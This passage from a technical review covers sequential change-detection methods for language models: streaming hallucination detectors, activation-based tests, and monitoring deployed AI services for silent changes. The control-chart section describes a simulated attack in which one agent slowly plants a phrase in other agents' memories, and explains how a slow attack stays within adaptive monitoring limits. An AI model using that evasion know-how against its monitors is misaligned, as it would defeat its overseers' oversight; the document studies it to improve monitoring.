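To interrupt an invented passage, an operator has to run a detector on each response as the model writes it. Itkin measured the detection delay of several such detectors.

### Delay and recall

The data come from RAGTruth, a public collection of annotated language model responses. The test set has 2,700 responses, 943 of which contain a hallucination. The 33 features include token probabilities, text statistics, and scores from a separate model that judges whether one text supports another.

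Two of the detectors treat each token separately. Logistic regression adds up the features with fixed weights, while boosted trees (a large set of small decision trees) can also combine them in nonlinear ways. Both raise an alarm when the estimated probability that the current token is hallucinated crosses a threshold. A recurrent neural network instead reads the tokens in order and carries 64 numbers forward as its memory. Itkin either applies a threshold to the network's output directly or feeds the output into a CUSUM:

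$$S_t = \max\{0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell_t - k\}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the network's estimate of the log-odds that token $t$ is hallucinated, and $k$ is the midpoint between the averages of $\ell_t$ on truthful and hallucinated tokens. For comparison, a Gaussian CUSUM replaces the network with the assumption that the features are independent and normally distributed, each with one mean and variance for truthful tokens and another for hallucinated ones.

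To compare the detectors fairly, Itkin joined the clean responses into one stream and chose thresholds that gave every detector the same average run length on it. The table shows each detector's average delay, in tokens, for the hallucinations it caught, then the percentage it caught (its recall). The row for random alarms is calculated as explained below.

| Detector | Run length 50 | Run length 100 | Run length 200 |
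|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Boosted trees | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Random alarms | 31 (29%) | 36 (28%) | 38 (20%) |
| Theoretical floor | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At an average run length of 100, the recurrent CUSUM is the fastest detector, but it misses about three quarters of the hallucinations. Itkin reports its recall as 24% here and 31% in a later comparison, without explaining the difference. The Gaussian CUSUM takes about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination, and its recall isn't reported. Its likelihood is wrong for these features, so its running sum accumulates noise, and adding features makes it worse.

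A detector can look fast because it catches only the easy cases. The boosted trees took 17.9 tokens on average but caught only 40% of the hallucinations. The fairest comparison in the table is at a run length of 200, where the trees and the recurrent CUSUM both caught about a third of the hallucinations, but the recurrent CUSUM took 13.3 tokens and the trees took 21.4.

Most of the improvement over logistic regression comes from scoring each token better. At a run length of 100, switching to boosted trees cuts the delay by 12.9 tokens, and feeding the trees' output into a CUSUM cuts it by another 4.5. The wider context available to the recurrent network cuts it by a further 1.9, which is within the noise. If a miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens.

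### One false alarm per response

An average run length of 100 tokens means a false alarm rate of 1% per token. A typical response has about 120 tokens, so a clean response gets 1.2 false alarms on average. If false alarms come at a steady rate, 70% of clean responses contain at least one. In the test set, that would be about 1,230 clean responses, compared with about 226 hallucinations that the recurrent CUSUM catches. False alarms that come in bursts would affect fewer responses, though the average per response would stay the same.

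This rate also makes the recall figures hard to interpret. Suppose a detector raises alarms at random on 1% of tokens, and a hallucination is equally likely to start anywhere in a 120-token response. The first alarm comes before the hallucination starts in 42% of responses, at or after the start in 28%, and never in the other 30%. Itkin counts any first alarm at or after the start as a detection, even if the invented passage has already ended. Random alarms therefore have a recall of 28%, with an average delay of 36 tokens.

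By this standard, logistic regression is hardly better than chance at any of the three run lengths. At a run length of 100, the recurrent CUSUM has no better recall than random alarms, although it is three times as fast. The boosted trees beat random alarms on both recall and speed. The calculation is approximate because responses vary in length and hallucinations may start at some positions more often than others. Still, it shows why such studies need a random baseline.

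In the table, the recall of the recurrent CUSUM rises from 19% to 32% as its threshold becomes stricter, because alarms that come too early count as misses. The limit on false alarms seems too loose for this detector, since many of its misses are probably responses in which it had already raised a false alarm. Itkin instead attributes the low recall to the limit being tight.

An operator would probably want false alarms in at most 1% of clean responses. That requires an average run length of about 12,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the evidence needed, from 4.6 nats to 9.4. The recurrent network's score would take about 12 tokens to supply that much evidence if tokens were independent. At a run length of 100, the actual delay was twice what this calculation predicts. A delay of 23 tokens may therefore be more realistic, and only about one in ten hallucinated passages lasts that long.

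### Why the delay is so far above the floor

The floor of 1.3 tokens comes from Lorden's bound. Itkin estimates that the 33 features supply 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token, and $\ln(100)/3.5 \approx 1.3$. A different estimator that does not assume normal distributions gives 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both figures are optimistic because the calculations assume neighbouring tokens are independent, even though several features are averages or running totals over many tokens.

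The recurrent network's score supplies much less evidence than the features contain. If the score is roughly normal and independent from token to token, its information rate is

$$I = \frac{2m^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

where $m$ is half the gap between its averages on truthful and hallucinated tokens, and $\sigma_0$ is its standard deviation on truthful ones. With $m=0.82$ and $\sigma_0=1.25$, this gives 0.86 nats, close to the 0.78 that Itkin measured. Multiplying the score by a constant changes $m$ and $\sigma_0$ equally, so making the network more or less confident does not speed up detection.

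Adding information to the features did not help either. Itkin generated five alternative responses to each prompt and scored each token by how much those responses contradicted the sentence containing it. The scores added an estimated 0.83 nats of information, but a network trained on the enlarged feature set was no faster at detection.

Much of the difference between truthful and hallucinated tokens lies in how widely the features vary. The shift in their averages accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. A CUSUM designed to detect changes in the features' variances and correlations had 6.5 percentage points higher recall than the boosted trees at a run length of 100, with a similar delay. The gain appeared only in responses from open-weight models. Of the two autoregressive tests for finished records, only Brandt's is suited to detecting a change in variance.

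### How autocorrelation led to a prediction of 126 tokens

The recurrent network's score changes slowly. On clean text, its correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.94, and its long-run variance is about 22 times its ordinary variance. The large-sample theory of the CUSUM uses two approximations:

$$\text{average run length} \approx e^{\omega h}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h}{m}$$

Here $h$ is the threshold and $\omega$ describes how quickly false alarms become rarer as the threshold rises. With independent scores, $\omega$ would be 0.95. A run length of 100 would then need a threshold of about 4.8, which a hallucination would reach in 5.9 tokens.

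Autocorrelation allows a high score to persist by chance for dozens of tokens, and one such stretch can raise the sum considerably. Itkin finds that $\omega$ falls by a factor of about 22, to 0.044. The threshold would have to be about 105. The predicted delay is about 126 tokens, longer than a typical response, but the observed delay was 11.5 tokens.

The formula fails because it applies only when the time between alarms is much longer than the time over which the score stays correlated. A false alarm every 100 tokens is too frequent, since 100 tokens cover fewer than five periods of 22 tokens. The first approximation also leaves out a constant multiplier, which matters little when the run length is very long. In 11.5 tokens the sum rises by only about 9, and $e^{0.044\times 9}$ is about 1.5, so the multiplier would have to be around 65 to give a run length of 100.

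Itkin did not test an autoregressive model of the score, which is an obvious alternative. Filtering with a coefficient of 0.94 would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.25 to about 0.43. If the score jumped by its full 1.64 at the first hallucinated token, the filtered score would rise by nearly four standard deviations at that token. But the filter would leave only 6% of the shift in later tokens, and if the network smooths its output, the score probably rises gradually instead of jumping.

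### A GLR test on 64 numbers

Itkin also ran a generalised likelihood ratio test on the recurrent network's 64 memory values. These values belong to the detector, not to the language model that wrote the response. The test first rescales them so that, on truthful text, they have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other. If $Z_t$ is the running total of the rescaled vectors, the statistic is

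$$G_t = \max_{t-50\,\le\, s\,<\,t}\ \frac{\lVert Z_t - Z_s\rVert^2}{2(t-s)}$$

This is the mean-shift GLR from the earlier sections, extended to vectors and limited to changes in the last 50 tokens. It fits both the size and direction of the shift. At an average run length of 100, it took 18.1 tokens and caught 22% of the hallucinations, while the CUSUM on the network's single score took 11.5 tokens and caught 31%. The same GLR caught only 2% when applied directly to the 33 features.

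The GLR does worse because it searches in every direction. When nothing has changed, and if tokens are independent, twice the score for one starting time follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom. This doubled score averages 64 and exceeds 93 in 1% of cases. For a single known direction, the average is 1 and the 1% threshold is 6.6. In either case, the shift in the memory values adds about 1.5 nats per token to the score, or 3 to the doubled score. The average doubled score would therefore take about ten tokens to reach the 1% threshold with 64 dimensions, and about two tokens with a single known direction.

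A further comparison supports this explanation. Itkin used labelled data to find the best fixed direction in the 64 dimensions and ran a CUSUM along it. This took 12.7 tokens and caught 31% of the hallucinations, almost the same as the network's own score. The memory values therefore contain a usable signal, but the GLR performs much worse because it has to estimate the signal's direction.

This result is weak evidence about the autoregressive test. Itkin's GLR treats successive vectors as independent and fits no autoregressive coefficients, although a network's memory is strongly autocorrelated. Its threshold came from trial runs on clean text, so the experiment did not check whether any theoretical threshold gave the right false alarm rate.

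### A lasting shift or a single spike

All of these tests assume that the data stay different for a while after the change. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined that assumption on RAGTruth responses from three Llama-2 models and a Mistral model. They used the AUROC to measure how well simple statistics of the token probabilities separated hallucinated tokens from truthful ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated token scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

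Entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but no statistic did much better than chance (0.5) for later tokens. A model's uncertainty seems to be high when it begins to invent something, such as a name, and then to drop as it continues from what it has written.

A CUSUM accumulates little evidence from such a signal. If the scores are normal with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.7 nats per token. An AUROC of 0.52 corresponds to about 0.0025 nats per token. At that rate, reaching the 4.6 nats needed for a run length of 100 would take more than 1,500 further tokens, but the median hallucinated passage in these data is only six to eight tokens long. Itkin's detectors can do better because they also use features other than token probabilities.

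Detecting a spike is a classification problem. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's activations to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented entity. In evaluation, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag it. This approach does not accumulate evidence over time, and an operator cannot tell from the probe's AUROC how often a clean response will trigger a false alarm.

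### Tests on a language model's own activations

No published study appears to have applied an autoregressive GLR test to a language model's activations. The test in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* would suit a projection of those activations, but the paper's real data came from telecommunications.

The closest work fits autoregressive models that switch between regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the activations of eight models at the end of each sentence of their reasoning. A single linear model predicting each vector from the previous one had an $R^2$ of about 0.51. A model with four regimes, each with its own coefficients and noise, reached 0.68 on new data. Some of this predictability may come from lasting differences between responses rather than from each vector's dependence on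 the previous one.

The residuals of the single linear model formed several clusters, and neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution fitted their sizes. An autoregressive test with one set of coefficients would therefore model the no-change case poorly. The series are also extremely short. Carson and Reisizadeh had about 40,000 transitions between sentences from 9,800 responses, or about four per response. They could fit a model to the pooled data, but a single response has too few transitions to estimate separate coefficients before and after a change.

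Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used a similar switching model to compare ordinary language models with versions trained to reason. It predicted the next sentence's activations better than a single autoregressive model did, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the sentences. The regimes matched recognisable stages of reasoning. In the reasoning models, the probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next was 0.77 to 0.82, so regimes lasted about five sentences on average.

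Healthy reasoning thus contains a change every few sentences. A test whose null hypothesis is a single unchanging autoregressive process would raise alarms throughout, and those alarms would be statistically correct. A more useful null hypothesis would allow the normal regimes and transitions between them. Harrasse and colleagues identify the regimes from the complete response, so their method would need a version that uses only past sentences to monitor a response as it is generated.

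Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. They average the activations within each step, train a network to score the steps, and mark the first step that scores above a threshold as the error. This version reads the whole response before scoring any step, so it cannot interrupt the model. It found the correct step in 93% of cases on one set of mathematical solutions but only 34% on another, where a threshold on token entropy was correct in 46%.

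The detector is also less accurate on models other than the one it was trained on. It found the first error in about 75% of cases when Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested it on the same model, but in only 27% to 35% when they tested it on a different one. A second detector kept its accuracy across models, but it can't score steps until the correct ones have been labelled, so it serves only to show that the activations contain a signal.

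Activations may also add little information beyond what is in the outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong error detector from output information alone. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. These figures are for errors in whole responses, so activations could still help to find where an error begins.

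### Limiting false alarms over a whole response

Long chains of reasoning give a sequential test more data than a 120-token response. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) runs a CUSUM on the entropy of each reasoning step to detect when a model moves from uncertainty to confidence. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses betting to decide when a model should stop reasoning and either answer or abstain.

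As with the earlier betting tests, the limit on false alarms covers the whole chain, however long it is. The guarantee holds only if the signal has no tendency to rise, given its past, when there is no reason to stop. It does not ensure that the answer is right when the signal rises.

Other monitors try to detect when a model has begun to repeat itself. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why token probabilities are a poor guide to this failure. In a loop, the model gives each next token a probability close to one, so the log-probability and the entropy are both close to zero. The difference between a token's surprise and its expected surprise is then also close to zero, so it provides no evidence of a loop, although it suits a betting test for altered sampling. The paper's detector therefore measures repetition directly and gives it more than twice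 the weight of sudden rises in entropy.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also uses the estimated time of the change. After an alarm, the software deletes the text back to 64 tokens before the estimated start of the change, and the model generates a new continuation from there. The detector scores 64-token windows that start every 32 tokens, and compares each score with reference scores from similar positions to correct for gradual trends along a response. But neighbouring windows share half their tokens, and the paper acknowledges that the correction does not remove the resulting dependence between scores. A 120-token response would contain only two complete windows.

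### Finding machine-written passages

Change detection is easier when the text is already complete. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides documents into passages written by people and by language models. One of its sentence scores is the average log-probability of the tokens minus its expected value under a language model. People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so human sentences tend to have lower scores.

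For a candidate boundary with $n_1$ sentences before it and $n_2$ after it, the test statistic is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\left|\bar y_1 - \bar y_2\right|$$

where $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ are the average scores on the two sides. If the scores are normal with equal variance, the largest value over all boundaries is equivalent to the GLR for one change in the mean. The algorithm computes it on many random stretches of the document and takes the shortest stretch that exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the search on either side of the boundary it has found, so it can handle several changes.

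Short sentences have noisier scores, so a weighted version of the test gives each sentence a weight inversely proportional to the variance of its score, or uses sentence length as a rough substitute for that weight. With length as the weight, a 40-token sentence counts eight times as much as a five-token one. Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using the same scores can locate a change much more accurately than the weighted test in the worst case.

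The evaluation used 100 documents from each of three collections. Language models rewrote part of each document so that it had one boundary between original and rewritten text. The error measure, WindowDiff, slides a window along the document and records how often the true and estimated numbers of boundaries within it differ. Lower values are better.

| Method | WikiQA | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
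| Classify each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Majority vote over neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Unweighted change-point test | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Weighted change-point test | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| TextTiling, a test for changes of topic | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The change-point tests did best or tied for best on all three collections. TextTiling never reported a boundary, so its row shows the error from always reporting no change. The change-point tests had considerably lower error than this on news articles but only slightly lower error on stories. The weighted test reported on average 2.6 too many boundaries per story and 1.7 too many per news article.

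These extra boundaries are false alarms. In theory, a suitable threshold makes them unlikely, even when neighbouring scores are dependent, provided the dependence fades quickly enough. However, stronger dependence requires a higher threshold, and the user would have to estimate its strength from a document that may have only a few dozen sentences.

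## Can they flag a change in a deployed AI service?

A faulty update to an AI service can persist for weeks, so a detector can collect far more evidence about it than about one invented passage. However, users and their questions also change over those weeks, which could trigger the detector even if the service stays the same. Operators can avoid this problem by testing the service with their own prompts.

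### Repeating the same prompts

If an operator sends the same prompt every hour, each time in a new conversation, all the responses come from one distribution as long as the model and the software around it stay the same. This removes daily cycles in topics, and trends along a response don't matter if every measurement comes from the same position in the response.

The responses are also close to independent, because none becomes part of another's context. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, which allows a permutation test. The analyst measures the difference between old and new responses, shuffles the pooled responses many times, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. This test has the right false alarm rate for any distribution, even with few responses.

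Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuated around their averages although the prompt never changed. A service processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different machines. Server load follows a daily cycle, so these fluctuations could be autocorrelated.

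Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to compare the average log-probability of each possible first token in two sets of replies. On slightly modified copies of open-weight models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training. A test based on 100 algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost \$0.14 with the log-probability method and \$332 with the algebra test.

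They also checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where one provider serves one model. They flagged a change when the difference between two neighbouring 24-hour windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the four providers they contacted confirmed a change, so the rule's false alarm rate is unknown.

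These series would suit the tests from earlier sections. Each endpoint supplied about 2,000 hourly values on average. AR($p$)-FOCuS could test them for jumps while allowing for autocorrelation, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

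Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the tokens themselves. Their method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If the model's internal scores for the two leading tokens differ by $g$, and other tokens are negligible, the first has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/\tau}}$$

at temperature $\tau$. Suppose the two are exactly tied and a small change to the model raises $g$ from 0 to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50% to 51.2%, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 99.3%, and a handful of samples is enough. If the first token had instead started with a lead of 2, it would have a probability of practically 100% both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast.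 As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change grows without limit for almost every direction of change if the leading tokens are tied, and shrinks to zero if they are not.

Rounding inside the model makes exact ties between the most likely tokens fairly common, though they should otherwise almost never occur. At a temperature of zero, small differences in the arithmetic then decide which tied token the model outputs. To find prompts that produce these ties, Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. With 2,000 candidates per endpoint, they found at least one such prompt for 76% of 131 endpoints, without using the costlier queries that some reasoning models require.

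They ran the monitoring study on an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had a suitable prompt:

1. For nearly all of the 53, they chose five prompts and collected 50 reference answers to each.
2. Once a day for 23 days, they collected three new answers to each prompt.
3. They computed the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token shares, and averaged it over the prompts.
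4. They reported a change if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes, a redirection on 29 January from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Two more changes involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had recently replaced, but they occurred at other providers, so this evidence is only indirect. The other five changes have no outside confirmation.

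Hourly checks would cost an average of \$0.52 per endpoint per year, so daily checks would cost about two cents. Finding the prompts and collecting the reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

### What a GLR version would add

The rule in this study compares a distance with a fixed threshold and counts days, so it is not a GLR test. It makes false alarms unlikely. Suppose each reference is an even split between two tokens. Three new answers to an unchanged prompt are all identical a quarter of the time, which gives a distance of 0.5, and otherwise the distance is one sixth. The average over five prompts therefore reaches 0.5 only if all five give three identical answers, which happens about once in 1,000 days. The probability of this happening on four given days in a row is about one in a trillion.

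This calculation assumes independent answers. If a provider moves its traffic to different hardware for a week, that could change how ties are broken throughout the week. Chauvin and colleagues count such a move as a change because it affects the outputs, but a customer might not want an alarm for it.

The rule is also insensitive to moderate changes. If the model starts returning only one of the two tokens on every prompt, the distance is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. If that token's share rises only from 50% to 80%, the average distance reaches 0.5 on just 4% of days, so four such days in a row would almost never occur. The rule mainly detects changes that produce new tokens, as replacing the whole model usually does.

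A GLR version would fit new token shares to all the answers since each candidate change day. With the reference shares $p_{iv}$ treated as known, its logarithm is

$$G = \max_{s}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{v} n_{iv}(s)\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{iv}(s)}{p_{iv}}$$

where $n_{iv}(s)$ is the number of times token $v$ has answered prompt $i$ since day $s$, and $\hat p_{iv}(s)$ is its share of those answers. A complete collapse adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, per answer. With 15 answers a day, the score is about 21 after two days. Six identical answers to each of the five prompts would occur by chance only once in 34 million two-day periods, so the analyst could raise an alarm in two days instead of four. The move from 50% to 80% adds 2.9 nats a day, so the test would detect it in about a week.

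The GLR would also estimate the day of the change, which helps an operator match it to a changelog. The score becomes infinite if a later answer contains a token missing from the reference answers, so the analyst must reserve a small probability for new tokens or fit the reference shares as well. When there are few answers, the false alarm rate also depends on the unknown shares. A permutation test avoids that dependence for a finished record, and simulating answers from the reference shares can give an approximate threshold for a stream.

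With so few answers, the choice of threshold matters a lot. The simplest test in the paper raises an alarm whenever one set of answers contains a token missing from the other. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, a test with three new answers has a 25% false alarm probability per prompt. Reducing that to one in a million would take 21 new answers. The live study therefore averaged over prompts and waited for several days.

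### Control charts for a system that learns

Fixed prompts cannot show how a service behaves towards its actual users. Live behaviour can also change for good reasons, especially when AI agents store new information and learn from each other. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) adapted Shewhart's factory control charts to systems of such agents in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*.

In their main simulation, five agents based on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed occasionally, like questions about the weather. At each step, software converted every agent's answers into vectors, measured how much the vectors differed between agents and times, and reduced the state of the whole system to one number, $S_t$. The chart raises an alarm when

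$$|S_t-\hat\mu_t| > k\,\hat\sigma_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window of $w$ values. Fixed limits keep the same window throughout, and adaptive limits always use the latest $w$ values.

For independent normal values, the false alarm probability at each step is

$$\alpha = \Pr\left(|t_{w-1}| > k\sqrt{\frac{w}{w+1}}\right)$$

where $t_{w-1}$ follows Student's $t$ distribution with $w-1$ degrees of freedom. The unknown mean and variance have dropped out, so the chart has a constant false alarm rate over both, even with a short window. With the 200-value window that Helm and colleagues used, the rate is 4.7% for $k=2$, 0.31% for $k=3$ and about one in 750,000 for $k=5$. With a window of only ten values, $k=3$ gives 1.9%.

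In practice, the values are not independent, as Helm and colleagues acknowledge. If $S_t$ were an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9, the false alarm rate for $k=3$ and $w=200$ would, by a rough calculation, be near 1%, three times the intended rate, and the alarms would come in bursts.

Helm and colleagues found that fixed limits gave repeated false alarms, because the system kept evolving after the reference window ended. Adaptive limits mostly avoided this, but they also stop flagging a harmful change if it lasts, because data from after the change eventually fills the reference window. Helm and colleagues prove that, if only the mean shifts, the alarm probability returns exactly to $\alpha$ after $w$ steps.

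For a large shift, the alarms stop much sooner because the shifted values inflate the estimated standard deviation as they enter the window. Helm and colleagues omit this effect from their analysis of this period. When a fraction $q$ of the window comes from after a very large shift, a new value lies only about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ standard deviations from the window's mean. This distance falls below 3 once $q$ exceeds 10%, so with $w=200$ and $k=3$ the alarms stop after about 20 steps, even if the fault continues.

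A slow change may cause no noticeable increase in alarms. Suppose the mean drifts upwards by 0.002 standard deviations per step for 800 steps. The average of the latest 200 values lags behind the current mean by only 0.2 standard deviations, so the alarm probability per step rises from 0.31% to about 0.37%. The drift would produce roughly three alarms, compared with two or three from a stable system over the same number of steps. By the end, the mean has moved by 1.6 standard deviations, and limits fixed before the drift would raise an alarm on about 8% of steps.

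In the simulated attacks, one agent answered a growing share of other agents' questions with a planted phrase, eventually reaching 75%. When the share took ten steps to reach that level, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the values mostly stayed within the adaptive limits, and the other agents ended up less accurate than after the fast attack. Helm and colleagues then ran 100 simulations of each condition, with a simple function in place of the language model. With $k=5$, they could barely distinguish the slow attack from no attack.

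They also simulated up to 100,000 agents. In one configuration, 100 attackers spread the phrase into the memories of 57% of the other agents, while the alarm rate was 0.65 times that of matched systems without attackers. With a smaller pool of questions and at least 1,000 agents, however, a single attacker reached every other agent, and the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

All these results come from charts computed retrospectively. The method that reduced the system to one number used the whole record, including steps later than the one being charted, so a live version would need coordinates fixed in advance.

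Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. A CUSUM that takes its reference from recent data has the same weakness. But an operator who knows which behaviour should stay constant can do better, in the simulation by applying fixed limits to the 40 questions with permanent answers and adaptive limits to the other ten. An attacker could still evade both sets of limits by slowly corrupting only the answers that are supposed to change.

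### How long a partial fault takes to detect

A fault in a deployed service often affects only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first bug sent some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

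Suppose the operator scores the quality of every request, and the bug lowers the score of an affected request by one standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of requests is affected, the overall mean falls by $f$ standard deviations, and each request supplies about $f^2/2$ nats of evidence. By Lorden's formula, a test for the mean that allows one false alarm per million requests needs about

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{f^2/2} = \frac{27.6}{f^2}$$

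independent requests to detect the fault. Anthropic also gives the shares for two other companies' cloud platforms that offer its models.

| Where the bug struck | Share of requests affected | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 430,000 |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 1,080 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 8.5 million |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 1.7 trillion |
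| A fault in every request | 100% | 28 |

An operator who scored 100,000 requests a day would need just over four days to detect the bug in its first phase. This estimate is optimistic. Anthropic does not say how much quality fell, and a loss of half a standard deviation would require four times as many requests. Its routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If each conversation has ten requests and their scores have a correlation of 0.3, the number of requests needed rises from 430,000 to about 1.6 million.

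The operator must also know the old mean very precisely. Estimating it to within a tenth of the 0.8% shift takes about 1.6 million reference requests. Ordinary changes in usage can have a larger effect than the shift. In the earlier example, the weekend rise in personal questions moved the correction rate by nearly five times as much, measured in standard deviations.

Because of similar noise, Anthropic's engineers could not at first distinguish early reports of the problem from normal variation in user feedback. Their own evaluations did not capture the problem, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms.

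Measuring narrower groups of requests helps far more than improving the test of the overall mean. Suppose the operator scores the short requests on each type of server separately. Every request in the faulty group then shifts by one standard deviation, so 28 of them are enough to detect the fault. The group makes up 0.8% of traffic, so those 28 arrive within about 3,500 requests. Each request belongs to only one group, so the total false alarm rate remains one per million requests.

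The second bug, which sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, shows the value of counting rare events. Suppose such characters normally appear in one answer per million and the bug raises this to one in 10,000. A test on the count would need about 38,000 requests, or roughly four occurrences, to detect the change. If each affected answer instead scored one standard deviation lower on quality, a test on the average score would need 2.8 billion requests. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

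Fixed prompts would have been slow to find the first bug if it only changed which of two tied tokens won. Five prompts, each answered three times an hour, give 360 answers a day. Such a bug would shift affected answers by one standard deviation, and if it affected 0.8% of answers, a test for the mean would need more than three years to detect it. If affected answers instead contained tokens never seen in the reference period, about three would appear each day, and the operator could notice them almost immediately.

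### Finding the cause of an alarm

Running fixed prompts alongside live traffic helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users, because the combination of alarms that go off narrows down the cause. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a similar approach for developers who depend on another company's model, combining test cases that reveal characteristic behaviour with continuous monitoring of live metrics.

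| Fixed prompts | Live traffic | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The model or its software changed |
| Alarm | No alarm | The change is too small to affect the live score, or affects something else |
| No alarm | Alarm | Users, topics or retrieved documents changed, or the fault does not affect the fixed prompts |

The two monitors have different delays, so the operator should wait before treating the absence of an alarm from one of them as evidence. A later incident shows that the last row is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes in products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant. The changes did not affect the programming interface that outside developers use, so fixed prompts sent through it would have raised no alarm, and an operator might have blamed the users.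 The operator therefore has to send the fixed prompts through the same product, with the same settings, that users have.

An operator who still has the old version can measure the effect of a change in users separately from the effect of a change in the system. Suppose 10% of answers failed an automatic check last month and 13% fail today. The operator runs a sample of today's prompts through the old version, and 12% of its answers fail. The change in users then accounts for two percentage points of the increase, and the change in the system accounts for one. Measuring the system's effect to within a third of a percentage point takes about 20,000 answers from each version. Customers can do this only if the provider keeps old versions available.

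*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler comparison of versions. The operator sends the same requests to the old and new versions and records the share for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to declining. Because the outputs are partly random, this share can be above zero even if the model has not changed. If a model answers a request 90% of the time and declines it otherwise, two runs of the same version will give different outcomes 18% of the time. The operator should therefore run the old version twice to get a baseline.

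When the monitored data include what people do with the outputs, a change in people's behaviour can look like a change in the system. Zhou and colleagues found that doctors restructured clinical notes or removed redundant content less often after the model update. Better drafts could explain this, but so could doctors beginning to trust the drafts too much. The rheumatologists' favourable reports support the first explanation. Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model used to describe a shift may identify something that occurs alongside the cause rather than the cause itself, so an expert still has to interpret the result.

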